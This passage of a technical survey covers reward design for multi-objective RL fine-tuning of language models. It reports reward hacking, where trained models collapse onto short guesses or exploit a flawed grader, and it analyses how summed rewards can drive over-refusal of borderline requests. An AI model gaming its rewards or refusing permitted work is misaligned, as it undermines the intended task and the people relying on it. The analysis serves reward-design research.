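The gap is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1 and one success gives more reward than none. If the combined reward is the plain average of the two rewards, one success gives 0.5. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the shortcut then averages 0.55 and the attempt 0.505, a gap of 0.045, even though the attempt is right 91 per cent of the time and the shortcut only 10 per cent. On a harder prompt with ρ = 0.2, the gap grows to 0.36.

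Their first theorem covers any symmetric rule that gives more reward for one success than for none, and at least as much for two as for one. Under such a rule, if training follows GRPO's average update, the probability of the shortcut approaches 1 from any starting point. In one simulation, the policy began with a 45 per cent probability of choosing the attempt and a 5 per cent probability of choosing the shortcut. The attempt became more likely at first, but after about 10,000 updates the shortcut's probability was 99 per cent.

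The theorem also holds for GRPO without division by the standard deviation. It doesn't cover normalising each component first. In simulations of that method with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, the shortcut took over when η was below about 0.18. Above that, the outcome depended on the starting policy.

Whether a takeover counts as a failure depends on what the developer wanted. Li and colleagues call it multi-reward hacking when every policy that is best under the combined reward earns less true reward than some policy that the combined reward ranks lower. If the developer values the main component at w and the secondary one at v, this happens in their model when ρw > v, so it doesn't happen if the developer values the two equally. With w = 0.9, v = 0.1 and the same η and ρ as before, the true reward is 0.83 for the attempt and 0.19 for the shortcut.

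Without the division by the standard deviation, putting the true values into the sum works in the model as long as the secondary weight is less than ρ times the main one. But ρ varies from prompt to prompt, and a weight low enough for the hardest prompts would have little effect on the others. With the division, a small weight cancels out in any group where no response earns the main reward, as it did in Wang's household-task experiments. When Li and colleagues simulated this with η at 0 and ρ at 0.2, the shortcut won even with a secondary weight one thousandth of the main one.

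The theorem does not apply to a product of the two rewards, because the product is zero when only one success occurs. But this means the main success alone also gets no reward. The shortcut and the attempt both have an average reward of η, so training does not favor the attempt.

### Removing the credit for shortcuts

The remedy is to pay for the main success alone, pay more for both, and pay nothing extra for the secondary success alone:

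f(1,1) > f(1,0) > f(0,1) = f(0,0)

Li and colleagues' version, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), uses the formula

R = main × (1 + λ × secondary) / (1 + λ)

where λ > 0 sets the size of the bonus. With λ = 1, a response gets 1 for both successes, 0.5 for the main one alone and 0 otherwise. The attempt's average now exceeds the shortcut's by (1 − η)ρ/(1 + λ), which is 0.405 in the example. Their second theorem says that the attempt's probability approaches 1 for any positive λ, provided that ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

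They tested the rule by training Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems, with responses cut off at 512 tokens. In one setting, the secondary reward was for brevity. In the other, it came from a deliberately flawed grader that rewarded any negative final answer, although the correct answer is negative for only about 5 per cent of the problems. The table shows pass@4, the chance that at least one of four sampled answers is correct, on 1,498 new problems.

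| Training reward | Pass@4 with brevity | Mean length with brevity (tokens) | Pass@4 with negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Product | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Sum with an adjustable weight | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 |
| Each component normalised first | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
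| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

The first row makes the untrained model look worse than it is, since answers that average 497 tokens must often hit the limit. Among the trained models, every method except TAG produced nine-token guesses when the brevity reward was included. TAG kept most of the accuracy, and its answers were 44 per cent shorter than those of the model trained on correctness alone.

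Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 kept this model from collapsing onto negative answers, but with the same weights almost every answer from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B became negative. The product may have failed with brevity because a nine-token guess was right about one time in five, while a long correct solution earned no reward.

The adjustable weight was a weaker test than it seems because it enforced a minimum for brevity rather than correctness. Li and colleagues adapted the method of Moskovitz and colleagues to require that at least half of the responses be short. Once the policy exceeded that minimum, the weight on brevity fell to 0 within about 20 steps and only correctness counted, but accuracy didn't recover. By then the policy had probably stopped producing worked solutions that training could reinforce. A minimum for correctness might have done better. A penalty for drifting from the original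 model didn't help either, since a β of 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse and a β of 1 kept the model from learning much.

The pattern was similar in programming. When a reward for fast programs was added to the correctness reward, Qwen3-4B's pass@4 fell from 0.593 to 0.350, and many programs were fast but wrong. TAG reached 0.595 and cut the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds.

### What the bonus can still cost

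With TAG, rewarding brevity still lowered accuracy. Qwen3-4B's single-attempt accuracy in mathematics was 43.8 per cent with TAG and 50.3 per cent with a reward for correctness alone. The drop was larger on two Llama models, from 76.6 per cent to 65.7 and 62.7. The adjustable weight, which had failed on the Qwen models, kept accuracy above 60 per cent on both Llama models.

The second theorem doesn't predict this loss, because it assumes that a genuine attempt earns both rewards as often as the shortcut does. Real solutions may have to choose between being short and being right. Suppose a policy that always answers briefly is right with probability p, and one that always answers at length is right with probability q. Their average rewards are p and q/(1 + λ), so the brief policy wins when

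p > q/(1 + λ)

At λ = 1, short answers that are right 30 per cent of the time earn more on average than long ones that are right 50 per cent of the time. So although a conditional reward gives wrong answers nothing for brevity, it can still favour brevity at the expense of some correctness. A smaller λ reduces this incentive, but in Li and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-1.7B, changing λ from 0.25 to 4 made little difference. Accuracy stayed between 25.4 and 28.2 per cent, compared with 31.0 per cent when only correctness was rewarded.

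### Larger weights or a conditional reward

Liu and colleagues compared the two remedies in their mathematics experiment, which rewarded DeepSeek-R1-7B for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. They first kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. Cutting it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, the competition benchmark, by at most 1.3 percentage points, because the length reward was so easy to earn that the model kept earning it even at half the weight. The share clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25.

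They then paid the length reward only for correct answers, with both weights at 1. These are the AIME results:

| Training | Accuracy | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

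With GDPO, which normalises each component first, the conditional reward raised accuracy above its starting point. It also led to more overlong answers, though still far fewer than before training. With GRPO the benefit was doubtful, because accuracy rose on AIME but fell by about one point on three of the four other benchmarks.

The condition also made the weight work as intended. As Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the conditional reward from 1 to 0.25, the share of overlong answers rose steadily with both algorithms. A designer can therefore use both, with the condition blocking the shortcut and the weight setting how much brevity matters among correct answers.

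### Two examples from agents that search

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes the same failure in an agent that answers questions by searching. The agent's reward simply added up correctness, grounding and three penalties. Correctness was measured by F1, here the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer.

Around step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on about 26.8 per cent of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding measure to about 88 per cent, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9 per cent. Training collapsed at step 1,302, when responses grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

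Verma's solution was to multiply the secondary terms by a factor that depends on F1:

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − penalties)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The factor is 0 for an entirely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 at an F1 of 1. Verma prefers this to an all-or-nothing condition partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. That argument is mistaken for GRPO, which uses the reward's values and never differentiates it. The better argument is that a partly correct answer still earns something for good searching.

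Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking, but there is little evidence for how much of the improvement came from the gate. In a later comparison, an agent trained on the ungated sum did worse but did not collapse, which suggests that other settings contributed to the original failure. Tests of the individual terms were also incomplete, because the run without grounding ran out of memory around step 618 and Verma paused the run without the cost penalty at about step 250.

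The formula also multiplies the penalties, so they vanish when the answer is entirely wrong, a side effect Verma doesn't discuss. An agent that fails after fifty repeated searches gets the same reward as one that fails after a single search. A perfect answer could even score below a wrong one, because the total at an F1 of 1 is negative once the penalties exceed the grounding reward by more than about 1.37.

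In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judging model that looks up evidence before deciding which of two long answers is better. The judge earned 1 for choosing the right answer and up to 0.5 more for choosing suitable search tools, but only if its verdict was right. When Hu and colleagues removed that condition, the judge searched too much in both training and testing. They attribute this to the reward for tool choice, which the judge could now earn with a wrong verdict. They don't report how much accuracy fell.

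Removing the tool reward altogether caused the opposite fault. The judge avoided searching, relied on its existing knowledge and became noticeably less accurate, so the secondary reward was worth keeping. Doubling its weight while keeping the condition made no statistically significant difference, with average accuracies of 89.6 and 86.9 per cent for the two weights. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that the condition matters more than the exact weight, at least when the developer wants to stop a shortcut.

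### Rare successes and the wrong main component

A conditional reward provides no signal about the secondary component until the policy earns the main one. As with a gate, the policy learns nothing from a group in which every response fails. Li and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by requiring ρ to be above 0, but progress can be slow even then. With ρ at 0.1 and η at 0.95, one of their simulations took 1.2 million updates to settle on the genuine attempt. Verma suggests training on worked examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks.

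A plain sum does give the policy a signal in such a group, but that signal pushes it towards the shortcut. Rewarding a secondary component from the start makes sense mainly when it helps the policy earn the main reward. For example, a math grader may mark a correct solution as wrong because it can't find the final answer. An unconditional format reward can then help the model get its first correct answers accepted, and the developer can make that reward conditional later.

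Putting the wrong component first does more harm than weighting the two equally. Suppose the developer makes brevity the main component in TAG and rewards correctness only if the response is short. With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, the shortcut averages 0.55 and the genuine attempt 0.1, so the shortcut leads by 0.45. That is ten times its lead under the equal sum when ρ is 0.9. The quality of the main grader matters more too, because a response that wrongly passes it also receives the secondary rewards.

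Li and colleagues try to avoid choosing a bad main component by measuring how far training on each component moves the model. Before the joint training, they train a copy of the model on each component alone for 300 steps. They then sample responses from each copy and compute the average log ratio of each token's probability under the copy to its probability under the original model. They choose the component whose copy has drifted least. The idea is that the original model almost never took shortcuts, such as answering every problem with a bare guess, so a copy that learns one should drift further.

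On Qwen3-4B, the brevity copy drifted by 4.18 per token and the correctness copy by 1.01. The method chose correctness as the main component in every setting tested. This choice depends on whose responses are averaged. Averaging over the original model's responses gave 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, which would have made brevity the main component. The brevity figure was low because the original model's responses hardly ever include the new guesses.

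Most developers don't need a measurement to know that correctness matters more than brevity. When they are unsure which reward matters more, low drift shows only that the model already tends to produce a behaviour. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward.

### When refusing is the easy way to earn a reward

None of these experiments included a safety score, so applying their results to safety is an inference. Refusing is an easy way to earn a safety reward, because a refusal is short, takes no skill and is safe on almost any prompt. Suppose helpfulness and safety each score 0 or 1 and the developer adds them. A refusal gets 1. An attempt that is helpful with probability h and safe with probability s averages h + s, so refusing wins when

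h + s < 1

When a user asks for a cake recipe, almost every attempt is safe, and answering scores higher than refusing. On a dual-use question where half the attempts are helpful and 40 per cent are safe, an attempt averages 0.9, which is less than the score for refusing. An equal sum would therefore cause over-refusal mainly on borderline questions that the model doesn't yet answer well.

Making one component conditional on the other changes the result, and the change depends on which component is conditional. The table uses TAG's formula with λ = 1 and gives the general explanation full scores for helpfulness and safety.

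| Answer about keyless cars | Helpfulness first | Safety first |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.5 | 0 |
| General explanation | 1 | 1 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 0.5 |

Helpfulness is the harder component here, so the reasoning used for correctness and brevity would make it the main reward. That removes the reward for needless refusals, but it also ranks dangerous instructions above a refusal. A brevity reward can safely disappear when an answer is wrong, but safety matters most when the rest of the response has failed. Verma's vanishing penalties have the same problem. If a penalty for deleting a database counted only when an agent completed its task, an agent that failed and deleted the database would not be penalized for the deletion, so penalties for harm should apply whether or not the task is completed.

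With safety first, the refusal keeps a reward of 1/(1 + λ), and the size of λ decides how much risk is worth taking. Suppose each attempt is either safe and helpful or unsafe, and is unsafe with probability u. Attempts average 1 − u, so they beat refusing when

u < λ/(1 + λ)

At λ = 1, attempting an answer earns more reward on average than refusing, even if almost half of the attempts are unsafe. At λ = 0.05, it does so only if fewer than about 4.8 per cent are unsafe. GRPO's rescaling within groups shifts these limits, but it also makes a small λ practical. On a harmless prompt where every response is safe, refusals get 0.95 and helpful answers get 1. Normalisation turns this difference into full-sized advantages, so the model can still learn to help where helping is safe.

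Choosing the main component by drift would be risky here. In Li and colleagues' simplified model, drift equals the negative logarithm of the behaviour's original probability. Learning to always refuse borderline requests would therefore mean a drift of 1.2 for a model that already refuses 30 per cent of them, and 6.9 for a model that refuses one in a thousand. If learning to answer helpfully meant a drift of 3 for both, the method would put safety first for the cautious model and helpfulness first for the model that hardly ever refuses.

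## Strict priority orders and how much slack to allow

A conditional reward that puts safety first still has an exchange rate between safety and helpfulness, because the size of its bonus determines how much risk an attempt to help is worth. A lexicographic order has no exchange rate, so if safety ranks first, no gain in helpfulness can make up for even a tiny loss of safety.

Among the four answers about keyless cars, the refusal with useful advice (D) and the bare refusal (C) both score 1.0 for safety, and D wins because it is more helpful. The general explanation (B) scores 0.9 and comes third, and the step-by-step instructions (A) come last. The strict order therefore ranks a bare refusal above a useful answer that is only 0.1 less safe. With a slack of 0.1, B, C and D count as equally safe, and B wins because it is the most helpful of the three.

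GRPO needs numerical rewards, so a developer has to convert the ranking into them. The simplest way is to give the lowest-ranked answer 1 point, the next-lowest 2, and so on.

| Answer | Strict rank | Advantage | Rank with slack of 0.1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −1.34 | 4 | −1.34 |
| B | 3 | −0.45 | 1 | 1.34 |
| C | 2 | 0.45 | 3 | −0.45 |
| D | 1 | 1.34 | 2 | 0.45 |

Under the strict order, training discourages the useful explanation and reinforces the bare refusal. The slack reverses both effects.

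### Nested sets of policies

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the order by repeatedly narrowing down a set of policies. Write Jᵢ(π) for policy π's average score on component i and εᵢ for the slack on that component. Starting from the set Π₀ of all policies, each step keeps those that come close enough to the best remaining one:

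Πᵢ = {π in Πᵢ₋₁ : (highest Jᵢ in Πᵢ₋₁) − Jᵢ(π) ≤ εᵢ}

Any policy in the last set is lexicographically optimal within the slack. If every ε is 0, the order is strict.

With slack, comparing responses in pairs can produce a cycle. Suppose three responses score 1.00, 0.92 and 0.84 for safety and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for helpfulness, and the slack is 0.1. The 0.92 response beats the 1.00 response on helpfulness, and the 0.84 response beats the 0.92 response on helpfulness, because each pair's safety scores are within the slack. But the 1.00 response beats the 0.84 response on safety, because the gap of 0.16 exceeds the slack. Nested sets avoid the cycle by measuring slack from the safest response. The cut-off is then 0.90, which leaves the 1.00 and 0.92 responses, and the 0.92 response wins on helpfulness.

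The winner then depends on which other responses are present. Without the 1.00 response, the cut-off falls to 0.82 and the 0.84 response wins. This is a risk in GRPO if a developer measures slack within each group. If every sampled answer is dangerous and the safety scores run from 0.1 to 0.2, a slack of 0.1 keeps them all, and training reinforces the most helpful one.

An absolute threshold avoids this. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a journey. Slack means arriving at most 20 per cent later than the fastest route allows, while a threshold means arriving within 30 minutes. With a safety threshold of 0.9, all scores above 0.9 are treated as equal, but differences between lower scores still matter, so the safest answer in the dangerous group ranks first.

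The definition by Skalse and colleagues also applies slack to a policy's averages, which can allow dangerous responses. Suppose the four answers are the only ones available and the slack on average safety is 0.2. The most helpful policy that qualifies gives B seven times in eight and A once in eight, averaging 0.8 for safety and 0.65 for helpfulness. If the developer applies the same slack to each response instead, A never qualifies. With no slack, the two versions agree, because a policy can reach the highest average safety only by practically always giving the safest available response.

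### Why exact ties are rare

Without slack, helpfulness matters only when two responses have exactly the same safety score. Ties can be common if the grader outputs 0 or 1, but they almost never happen if it outputs a probability such as 0.9731. With probabilities, the order in practice ranks responses by safety alone. On a harmless request, a nearly useless answer can come first because of a tiny, meaningless difference in safety scores.

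The slack should be large enough to allow for the grader's noise. Suppose sixteen answers are equally safe and the grader's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest score will be about 0.035 above the true value on average, so a slack of 0.02 would exclude most of the group. Keeping all sixteen typically requires a slack of about 0.07.

The gap between acceptable and dangerous answers sets the upper limit on slack. In the example about keyless cars, B wins with any slack from 0.1 to just under 0.9, because no answer scores between 0.1 and 0.9. If the safety scores of real responses have no such gap, the developer has to decide how much safety to give up for helpfulness, a decision the strict order was meant to avoid.

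Skalse and colleagues suggest making the slack a proportion of the best score when the scale of the scores is unknown. They also suggest rounding the scores, so that the rounding error serves as the slack. Rounding avoids the circular comparisons, but it puts fixed boundaries between grades. With a boundary at 0.95, for example, scores of 0.949 and 0.951 get different grades, while 0.951 and 0.999 count as equal.

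### Why no single score can represent the order

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) notes that no single number can represent a lexicographic order over continuous scores. To see why, suppose that safety and helpfulness can each take any value from 0 to 1, and that some function f gives higher numbers to higher-ranked responses. For each safety level s, a fully helpful response (s, 1) ranks above a useless one (s, 0), so there is a gap between f(s, 0) and f(s, 1). Gaps for different safety levels can't overlap, because even a useless response ranks above a fully helpful one that is less safe.

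Every gap contains a fraction, a ratio of two whole numbers, so each safety level has a fraction of its own. But all the fractions fit into one infinite list, and the safety levels don't, because they include every number between 0 and 1. There aren't enough fractions for all the safety levels, so f can't exist.

Shakerinava and colleagues trace the problem to one axiom of expected utility theory. The theory says that a single number can represent preferences between gambles if the preferences satisfy four axioms:

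- **Completeness:** a person can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity:** if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if q lies between p and r, some mix of p and r is exactly as good as q.

A lexicographic order violates only the continuity axiom. Continuity implies that a gamble between a useful safe answer and a catastrophe is as good as a bare refusal if the chance of catastrophe is small enough. Shakerinava and colleagues replace continuity with an axiom they call Safety First, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome makes a gamble worse than every safe one. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences without continuity still have utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers compared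 lexicographically. With one unsafe outcome, the list has two entries. The first is the probability of safety, and the second is the average value of the safe outcomes, which breaks ties.

If an answer has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing the catastrophe and a refusal has none, the axiom ranks the refusal higher, however useful the answer is. Exact ties are as rare as they are for graded scores, because probabilities are also continuous. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that the order suits only goals that people can't trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

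Allowing slack also violates independence. Suppose the threshold for average safety is 0.9. B beats D because both reach the threshold and B is more helpful. But when each is mixed with A in equal parts, average safety falls to 0.5 for the mix with B and 0.55 for the mix with D. Both are below the threshold, so the safer mix, the one with D, wins.

### Encoding an order in whole-number grades

With a limited number of grades, one number can represent the order. If safety runs from 0 to 3 and helpfulness from 0 to 4, the rule is

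R = 5 × safety + helpfulness

One grade of safety adds 5, and helpfulness can add at most 4, so helpfulness never outweighs safety. This is a weighted sum, and training can use it like any other reward. GRPO gives a group of four responses these advantages:

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | R | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and thorough | 3 | 4 | 19 | 1.16 |
| Safe but barely useful | 3 | 1 | 16 | 0.79 |
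| Dangerous and thorough | 0 | 4 | 4 | −0.72 |
| Dangerous and useless | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.23 |

The barely useful response gets two thirds of the reinforcement of the thorough one, even though it is three grades less helpful. If the group contained only the two safe responses, their advantages would be 1 and −1. Helpfulness therefore has its full effect only when every response in a group is equally safe.

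The encoding also ranks detailed dangerous instructions above vague ones. If every response in a group has a safety grade of 0, training reinforces the most thorough one. A developer can prevent this by giving all responses in the lowest safety grade the same reward, which adds a safety gate to the priority order.

Each added component makes the weights more extreme. Four components with ten grades each need weights of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1, and the last component has almost no effect in a group where the first varies.

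*EvoIdeator*, which trains a model to write research proposals, calls its reward lexicographic, but the published formula doesn't preserve the order. A judging model checks whether a proposal meets each of five primary criteria, such as feasibility and a sound method, and four secondary criteria, such as writing and length. If the proposal meets at least four primary criteria, the reward counts only the primary ones. Otherwise it counts all nine.

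| Criteria met | Published reward | 5 × primary + secondary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 primary, 4 secondary | 6 | 14 |
| 3 primary, 4 secondary | 7 | 19 |
| 4 primary, 4 secondary | 4 | 24 |
| 5 primary, 0 secondary | 5 | 25 |
| 5 primary, 4 secondary | 5 | 29 |

A proposal that meets three primary criteria and all the secondary ones scores 7, more than a proposal that meets all nine. If the first proposal then meets a fourth primary criterion, its reward drops to 4. A misprint seems unlikely because the paper's explanation matches the formula. According to that explanation, counting all the criteria met encourages progress early in training, and the reward then concentrates on the primary criteria. The last column shows a rule that would preserve the priority order.

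*EvoIdeator* attributes the trained model's weak results on innovation and length to the priority given to scientific rigour. After one round of revision, 18 per cent of the trained model's proposals met the length limits, compared with 33 per cent of the original model's. But innovation rose from 41 to 47 per cent and good writing from 92 to 99 per cent.

A judge not used in training found that the trained model's first drafts met an average of only 1.45 of the five primary criteria, and its revisions met 3.17. The great majority of first drafts would therefore have been scored by the plain count of all nine criteria, so the experiment gives little evidence of what a true lexicographic reward would do.

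### Choosing actions by priority

Agents that act in several steps need a way to apply the order before they know how a task will end. Value-based algorithms estimate an action value Qᵢ(s, a), the total of reward i that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards. Tercan and Prabhu describe how Gábor and colleagues (1998) adapted these estimates to thresholds:

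Qᵢ(s, a) = min(τᵢ, average of [rᵢ + γ × max Qᵢ(s′, a′)])

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, τᵢ the threshold and γ the discount on later rewards. The maximum covers only actions that are acceptable on every higher-ranked component. In each state, the agent keeps the actions with the highest capped value on the first component, then compares those actions on the second, and so on. The last component has no threshold.

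The value-based method of Skalse and colleagues uses a tolerance τ below the best value instead of a fixed threshold:

1. With a small probability that shrinks over time, the agent tries a random action.
2. Otherwise, it finds the highest value of the first reward and drops every action more than τ below it.
3. It repeats this with the next reward, using only the remaining actions.
4. After the last reward, it picks at random among the actions that are left.
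5. It observes the result and updates its estimate for every reward.

The update moves each estimate a fraction α of the way towards the new evidence:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α)Qᵢ(s, a) + α(rᵢ + γᵢ × max Qᵢ(s′, a′))

Again, the maximum covers only the actions left after filtering by the higher-ranked rewards. Skalse and colleagues describe the 1998 algorithm as a version of theirs with a tolerance of 0, but this leaves out the 1998 algorithm's thresholds.

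Skalse and colleagues prove that the method reaches a lexicographically optimal policy under several conditions. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, so the method doesn't guarantee safety during learning. The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions. They presumably mean the smallest nonzero difference, because the condition as written rules out ties, and without ties the lower-priority rewards never matter. They acknowledge that a developer usually can't know this difference in advance.

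For a larger tolerance, they prove that the eventual loss on the first reward is at most

τ / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.99, a slack of 0.01 can reduce the discounted return by a full unit, because the agent can use the slack again at every step. A slack that looks negligible for one response can therefore permit a serious loss of safety over a long task.

### How slack fails over many steps

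Tercan and Prabhu use a small maze to show how both versions can fail. The agent's first priority is to reach a goal, which gives a reward of R, and its second is to avoid penalty squares. The direct route takes two steps but crosses a penalty square, while a detour that avoids penalty squares takes four. The agent should take the detour, since it reaches the goal either way.

With capped values, only the action that enters the goal can reach the threshold. An action one step earlier is worth γ times as much, and one two steps earlier γ² times as much. These earlier actions all fall below the threshold, so the agent still tries to increase their value and takes the shortest route through the penalty square. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the algorithm discounts the capped value too. Without a discount, every action has the same value, so the agent has no reason to enter the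 goal.

The slack must meet two requirements that can conflict. At the start, the direct route is worth γR and the detour γ³R, so the slack must be at least R(γ − γ³) to allow the detour. Next to the goal, entering is worth R and waiting one step is worth γR, so the slack must be less than R(1 − γ) to rule out waiting. If R is 1 and γ is 0.9, the slack must be at least 0.171 and less than 0.1, so no value works. The two requirements are compatible only if γ is below about 0.62, but developers normally set it close to 1.

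A longer maze has two rows of squares with a penalty of 5 and two with a penalty of 4. Avoiding any row takes two extra steps, and a sensible agent might take the detour only for the larger penalties. No single slack or threshold produces this behaviour. Because of the discount, a detour reduces the return more near the goal, so a slack that permits the last detour also permits all the earlier ones.

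These failures don't affect a strict order in the same way. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a finite problem with discounting, an agent that always takes the lexicographically best action follows the best policy from every starting state and never needs to randomise. Tercan and Prabhu point out that the equation behind action values doesn't hold once thresholds are added. Designers therefore have to choose between a strict order, which is easier to learn over many steps but often ignores the lower components, and slack, which lets those components affect the agent's actions but can stop it from finishing its task.

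Tercan and Prabhu tried several repairs that kept the action values, and two of them had little success. One learned from the agent's actual next action instead of the best one, and its policies oscillated. The other returned to the first component to settle ties on the second, but its success depended heavily on two thresholds that the designer had to set together. They also describe two repairs that work, including one for problems with two objectives, but say each is limited either in its convergence or in the tasks it suits.

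### Changing the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters without choosing actions from a table of values. In their version for these methods, Skalse and colleagues maximise the first objective and record the level it reaches, k₁. They then maximise the second while keeping the first above k₁ − τ, where τ is the allowed slack, and continue down the list. They enforce each requirement with an adjustable Lagrangian weight, as Safe RLHF does. Safe RLHF needs a safety limit in advance, whereas this method bases the limit on the level of safety reached during training.

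The stages run at the same time, with slower learning rates for lower-ranked objectives. With two objectives K₁ and K₂, the parameters move in the direction

(β₁ + λβ₂)∇K₁ + β₂∇K₂

where β₁ and β₂ are the learning rates, λ is the adjustable weight and ∇ marks an objective's gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. At each step the method therefore trains on a weighted sum in which the first objective counts λ + β₁/β₂ times as much as the second. Since β₂ shrinks faster than β₁, this ratio grows without bound.

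Instead of using weights, Tercan and Prabhu find the most important objective that is still below its threshold and start from its gradient. If a step in that direction would reduce a more important objective, they turn the direction towards that objective's gradient. Suppose safety's gradient is (1, 0) and helpfulness's is (−1, 1). A step at right angles to the safety gradient, (0, 1), can still lower safety if the safety function is curved, so they add a margin. With a margin of 10 degrees, the direction becomes about (0.17, 0.98), which raises safety slightly. If no direction satisfies every margin, training stops.

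This method solved mazes on which thresholded action values failed, but not reliably. When avoiding penalties was the top priority, 7 of 10 runs found a policy that succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time, compared with only 4 of 10 when reaching the goal was the top priority. In another test, an agent searched a tree for the fruit with the right mix of six nutrients. The method succeeded when it was given a suitable margin, but thresholded action values and the version without a margin both failed.

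Skalse and colleagues tested their methods on three safety problems, with ten runs of each algorithm, and compared them with methods that used preset limits. In a cart-balancing task, their value-based method earned the most reward among the safer policies. Their two policy-gradient methods more aggressively reduced the penalty for leaving the safe area and earned less reward.

The second problem was a grid with unsafe squares, where the agent moved in a random direction 10 per cent of the time. The value-based agent was the safest but earned no reward. With random moves, any trip past unsafe squares carries some risk, so staying put may be the best choice for an agent that puts safety strictly first. Such an agent resembles a language model that refuses every borderline question. The two policy-gradient methods were about as safe as most of the alternatives and earned the most reward.

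In the third, a simulated car had to cross a busy intersection. With every method, the car collided about as often as one acting at random, but it still learned to reach its destination more often. Skalse and colleagues say that their methods fail gracefully when the first objective is too hard, because they go on to improve the second. This seems more like a fault when the first objective is safety, because the car arrives more often without being any safer, and a rising task reward could hide that from the developer.

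### Compared with limits and penalties

Shakerinava and colleagues use the example of a route past an unsafe area to compare a lexicographic order with two alternatives, a limit on risk and a fixed penalty. The lexicographic order gives a route around the area, while the fixed penalty gives a route through it because that route is shorter. A risk limit of zero gives the same route as the lexicographic order, and a looser limit allows the shortcut. If every route carries some risk, a limit of zero has no solution, but the lexicographic order still gives the route with the least risk.

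When the options are few and known, a weighted sum can reproduce a strict order if the top priority has a large enough weight. It ranks all four answers about keyless cars in the strict order if safety has more than 5.5 times the weight of helpfulness. But adding an answer that is only slightly less safe and much more helpful could require a larger weight. Shakerinava and colleagues also accept that an ordinary reward may be enough for a fixed, known environment.

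*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) tested a priority order on robot control and simulated driving, learning only from recorded behaviour so that training caused no accidents. The method first reduces a safety cost, such as collisions, and then raises reward while an adjustable weight holds the cost under a limit. Although it is named after lexicographic (strict priority) order, its final objective is that of an ordinary constrained problem, to earn the most reward among the policies within the limit. The first phase gives the policy a safer starting point, but the objective doesn't require the policy to stay as safe as possible.

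Three of the six methods stayed within the cost limit on all 12 tasks. The table shows each cost as a fraction of that limit.

| Method | Reward, 5 Safety Gymnasium tasks | Cost | Reward, 7 Bullet Safety Gym tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR (hard constraints) | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| LSPC-O (separate safety model) | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

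LexiSafe had the highest average reward of the three methods but also the highest average cost. A strict order on these costs would put FISOR first and LexiSafe last. If the slack is wide enough that any cost below the limit is equally acceptable, the ranking reverses and LexiSafe comes first.

In a driving simulator, Yang and colleagues also compared a weighted sum with a version of LexiSafe that handles several costs. For the weighted sum, they gave speeding a weight of 1 and tried weights of 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 for crashes. None of the weights produced a satisfactory policy, and raising the crash weight didn't reliably reduce crashes. LexiSafe met both limits and kept a high reward, whether crashes or speeding ranked first. In each case, the first-ranked cost fell first, then the other, and the reward rose only after that.

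This is the most direct comparison between a priority order and fixed weights, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the order. LexiSafe also had cost limits, adjustable weights and a separate value estimate for each cost, none of which the baseline had. The baseline's learning method may also have hurt its results. It weights each recorded action by the exponential of its advantage, so multiplying crash costs by 5,000 could make the weights so extreme that a few actions dominate training. A weighted sum with the same limits and adjustable weights, but without the separate phases, would have been a fairer comparison.

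## Products and multiplicative penalties

A weighted sum has the same exchange rate between safety and helpfulness everywhere, and a strict priority order has none. With a product, the exchange rate depends on the scores and gets steeper as safety gets worse. For two components, the rule is

R = h^a × s^b

where h is the helpfulness score, s the safety score, and a and b are exponents that the developer chooses. Taking logarithms gives

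ln R = a ln h + b ln s

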